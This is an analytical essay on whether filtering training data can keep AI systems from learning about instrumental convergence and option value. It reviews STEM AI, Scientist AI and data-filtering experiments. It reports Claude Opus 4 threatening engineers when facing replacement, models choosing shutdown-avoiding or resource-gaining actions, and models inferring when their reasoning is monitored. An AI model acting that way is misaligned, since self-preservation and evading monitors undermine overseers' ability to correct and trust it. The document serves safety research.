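Hubinger's STEM AI proposal was to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internal workings to check that it considered nothing else. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he predicted that, despite the restriction, the best possible systems of this kind would have instrumental goals that put them at odds with people. He hoped the restriction would still make such behaviour easier to prevent in practice, partly because a model that represents agents such as people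 may become more like an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant thought the risk from representing agents was real but small. A system that considered only its own subject might also build a second system that considered other things.

In *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), Beren Millidge proposed instead removing text about how AI models work internally and how researchers detect and counter their misbehaviour. He accepted that "An AI that knows literally nothing is very safe, but also useless", but guessed that removing this text could make AI much safer with almost no loss of general ability.

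More recent proposals have moved away from withholding knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends a "Scientist AI", which would help researchers without being an agent. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system, and proposes limiting only the last two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that a system can predict agents and the consequences of actions without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal. On this approach, a system could know that resources are useful without seeking any, so its designers would not need to hide the theorem.

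Hubinger pointed out a difficulty with an earlier proposal of this type. A system that can identify the best action for some agent probably has to search for it, so the system already contains an optimiser. If prediction and optimisation are this hard to separate, restricting knowledge may still be worthwhile as a second precaution.

### Why withholding might be futile

The history of option value suggests an argument that no restriction of this kind could hide it:

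1. Several groups of people found these results independently.
2. Results that people find so often are easy.
3. What is easy for people is easy for a strong mathematical system.
4. If a system can easily derive something, nobody can keep it from that system.

People repeatedly found only the simplest results, so the argument applies to little beyond the two inequalities. Even those are easy to overlook, although their proofs are simple.

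A strong mathematical system would find the proofs easy, but it is harder to say whether it would notice that they matter. A system trained on mathematics lacks people's practical experience of waiting for news and running out of money. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says the creative core of mathematics is discovering and understanding concepts, which he considers a larger task than proving theorems. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* says that AI models solve problems creatively but have not developed conceptually new theories, though it guesses that this will change fairly soon. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics* (2026), the greatest difficulty for AI may be extracting the relevant structures from the empirical world.

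Option value needs no new theory, however, and a mathematical system could encounter it in its own work. Suppose a system has ten hours to prove a theorem and knows two equally promising approaches, exactly one of which will work. Each takes six hours to try. If the system picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of success, because four hours are too few to try the other. If it first spends an hour on a test that shows which approach will work, it is certain to succeed. With twelve hours, it could try both and would not need the test.

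This purely mathematical example shows the value of both learning first and having spare resources. A system that proves a general lemma before it is clear which theorem will require it is also gathering resources. Limiting a system to mathematics therefore removes other people's discussions of option value but leaves many of the situations in which it arises. The system might learn good habits for finding proofs without stating them as a general result.

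The final premise treats what a system could derive as if the system had already derived it. Any system that can multiply could work out the product of any two 20-digit numbers, but it will only ever work out a tiny fraction of these products. A theorem affects what the system does only if something leads the system to derive it. Designers can make this less likely but can't rule it out, since a single question from a user might be enough.

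### What a designer could remove

The cost of removing an idea depends on how much useful mathematics would have to go with it.

| What the designer removes | What the system loses as well | Whether the system could rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| The two inequalities | Maxima and averages, on which most of applied mathematics depends | Yes, in a few lines |
| Optimal stopping and Markov decision processes | Parts of probability, statistics and computer science | Yes, starting from the learn-first inequality |
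| The theorems about most goals | Almost nothing | Yes, if something prompts the question |
| Words such as "agent", "resource" and "shutdown" | Game theory, and the usual names of many problems | The mathematical structure, but not what the words refer to |
| Facts about the system's own situation | Little mathematics, but much of its use in programming and AI research | No, unless its data or its users reveal them |

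Withholding probability theory would not be enough to hide the larger-set inequality, because a system that can sort a list has what it needs to work out that adding items never lowers the maximum.

The theory of optimal stopping covers when to stop waiting and act. In a simple case, a player sees random numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and must either keep the current number or discard it for good. If only one number is left, she has to take it, and it averages 0.5. If she expects v from the numbers that come after the current one, she should keep the current number X only if it is greater than v. Her position before she sees X is therefore worth

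E[max(X, v)] = (1 + v²)/2

This gives 0.625 with two numbers left, 0.695 with three and 0.742 with four. Each step applies the learn-first inequality again, working backwards from the end. Much the same method solves Markov decision processes. A designer who removed both subjects would give up much useful mathematics, and a capable system could soon recover the basic method.

The theorems about most goals are easy to remove because they appear in a small literature. But the simplest of them, the nine-in-ten result, is an ordinary probability exercise about which of ten random numbers is the largest. Removing the literature would take away the interpretation of those numbers as how much an AI system values different outcomes. That interpretation is also the least secure part. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautions that many such models rely on concepts, like an AI system's "goals",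 that researchers don't understand well and can't observe directly in general-purpose AI.

Removing the words that link mathematics to agents is hard. Mathematicians write about gamblers, travelling salesmen and prisoners, and a filter that rejected every text containing "player" or "strategy" would delete most of game theory. A designer could instead rewrite the texts in neutral terms. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keyword filters can easily remove specific facts, but removing an abstract concept takes a trained classifier. It adds that better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. The system could not learn from theorems what "shutdown" refers to, but a user could explain it in a sentence.

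The axioms of arithmetic don't imply facts about the system's own situation, such as that it runs on a computer, that people can turn the computer off, and that other computers exist. The same theorems would hold in a universe with no computers. But such facts can leak in. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. The proof language Lean is itself software, and the files in its main library begin with their authors' names. A designer would have to remove these traces as well as the obvious documents.

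### Why facts are easier to withhold than theorems

A ten-digit telephone number and the product of two five-digit numbers are about the same length. A system that has never seen the telephone number can only guess it, with one chance in ten billion of being right, and thinking longer won't improve its chances. But it can calculate the product almost immediately, even if nobody has ever written it down.

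In classical information theory, a fixed calculation cannot add information, so the product of two numbers contains only information that was already in them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is the wrong way to measure what a reasoner with limited time can learn. For such a reasoner, computation can create useful information. The paper points out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, likewise learned superhuman play from the rules alone.

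If a theorem is removed from the training data, the system can therefore still derive it by calculation, but for some results the calculation is far too long. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number into a long string of digits. The secret number determines every digit, but a reasoner without it can't distinguish the string from real randomness in any practical amount of time. The two inequalities, by contrast, take very little calculation to derive.

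*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing every document in a harmful collection leaves the trained model with no information from that collection, but the remaining documents may still teach it much of what it needs for the same task. A textbook chapter on averages, for example, would be enough for a capable model to derive the learn-first inequality.

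### What happened when researchers filtered training data

The best evidence that knowledge can be withheld from a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the training documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those it judged harmless. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

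The filtered models' ignorance also lasted. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the removed subject, they were more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as models that had received safeguards only after training. But the filtered models used a passage containing the answer well when the researchers supplied one. This seriously limits the use of filtering to hide mathematics, because a system that can derive a theorem can supply the missing passage itself.

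Filtering at other scales has had mixed success. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved the model's useful abilities. Labelling the text accurately is a major obstacle. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but 56% of the documents it removed were harmless.

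Other researchers have filtered text about AI itself, which is closer to hiding instrumental convergence. In tests before its 2025 release, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers after learning it could be replaced. Anthropic attributed this to internet text portraying AI as evil and eager to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). In a correction to its own earlier article, Silicon Canals (2026) notes that this is the researchers' preferred hypothesis, not a proven cause.

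In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They left the training text of the first version unchanged and removed most discussion of AI from that of the second, discarding about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action would help with many possible goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

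| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the bottom right figure shows that the good examples also helped in unfamiliar situations. Removing text about AI clearly changed the model's choices, and lowered its average ability after further training by about one percentage point. But the filtered model was still trained on text about people who hoard money and seize power. It probably lost an association between AI and this behaviour but kept the idea that resources are useful.

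Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on filtered data did worse because its training data contained almost no such decisions. However, their models were small and answered simple two-choice questions instead of carrying out tasks.

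O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge and badly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that tendencies do respond to filtering, but only partly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides further evidence that they respond. Its filter removed conversations predicted to cause misbehaviour and did at least as well as the alternatives on all four models tested.

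Text can also pass on a tendency without containing any example of it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on records of another AI system's work. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not eliminate the models' misbehaviour, but using records that were harmless from the start reduced it. The experiment involved agents carrying out tasks rather than writing proofs, but a mathematical system trained on a general-purpose model's solutions may also learn more than mathematics from them.

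### Withholding as delay

Withholding knowledge may still be useful if it makes an idea come up less often. Suppose instrumental convergence comes up in one task in 100 for a system that has read about it, but in one task in 100,000 for a system that has to derive it. The second system has only about a 10% chance of reaching the idea at least once in 10,000 tasks, but it is almost certain to do so in a million.

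If the system's developers restart it from the same saved copy after each task, as Drexler suggested, it will derive the idea in about ten of the million tasks and lose it each time. If the system keeps notes, or its developers later train it on records of its own work, a single derivation could affect every later task.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much filtering training data can slow a model's learning of a subject. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve related knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents because models can learn from short fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

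At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which eases the worry that larger models will overcome a filter. But medicine consists largely of facts that a model can't work out for itself. Filtering would probably slow the discovery of a one-line theorem far less, though nobody has measured by how much.

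A delay could also help people who monitor the system. A model that has to derive the argument for gathering resources may leave visible steps in its written reasoning, while one that has read the argument may apply it without writing it out. This advantage is greater if the model hasn't learned that people read its reasoning. Tice and colleagues generally favour adding good examples over filtering, but they make an exception for detailed discussions of monitoring, which could help a model infer when people are observing its reasoning.

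Details of how a particular company monitors its systems are a much better target for filtering than option value, because they are specific, appear in relatively few documents and can't be derived mathematically. The drawback of removing them is that a system that knows nothing about monitoring can't help people improve it. Hubinger saw the same drawback in STEM AI, which could speed up the development of powerful technology, including more advanced AI, without being able to help make that AI safe.
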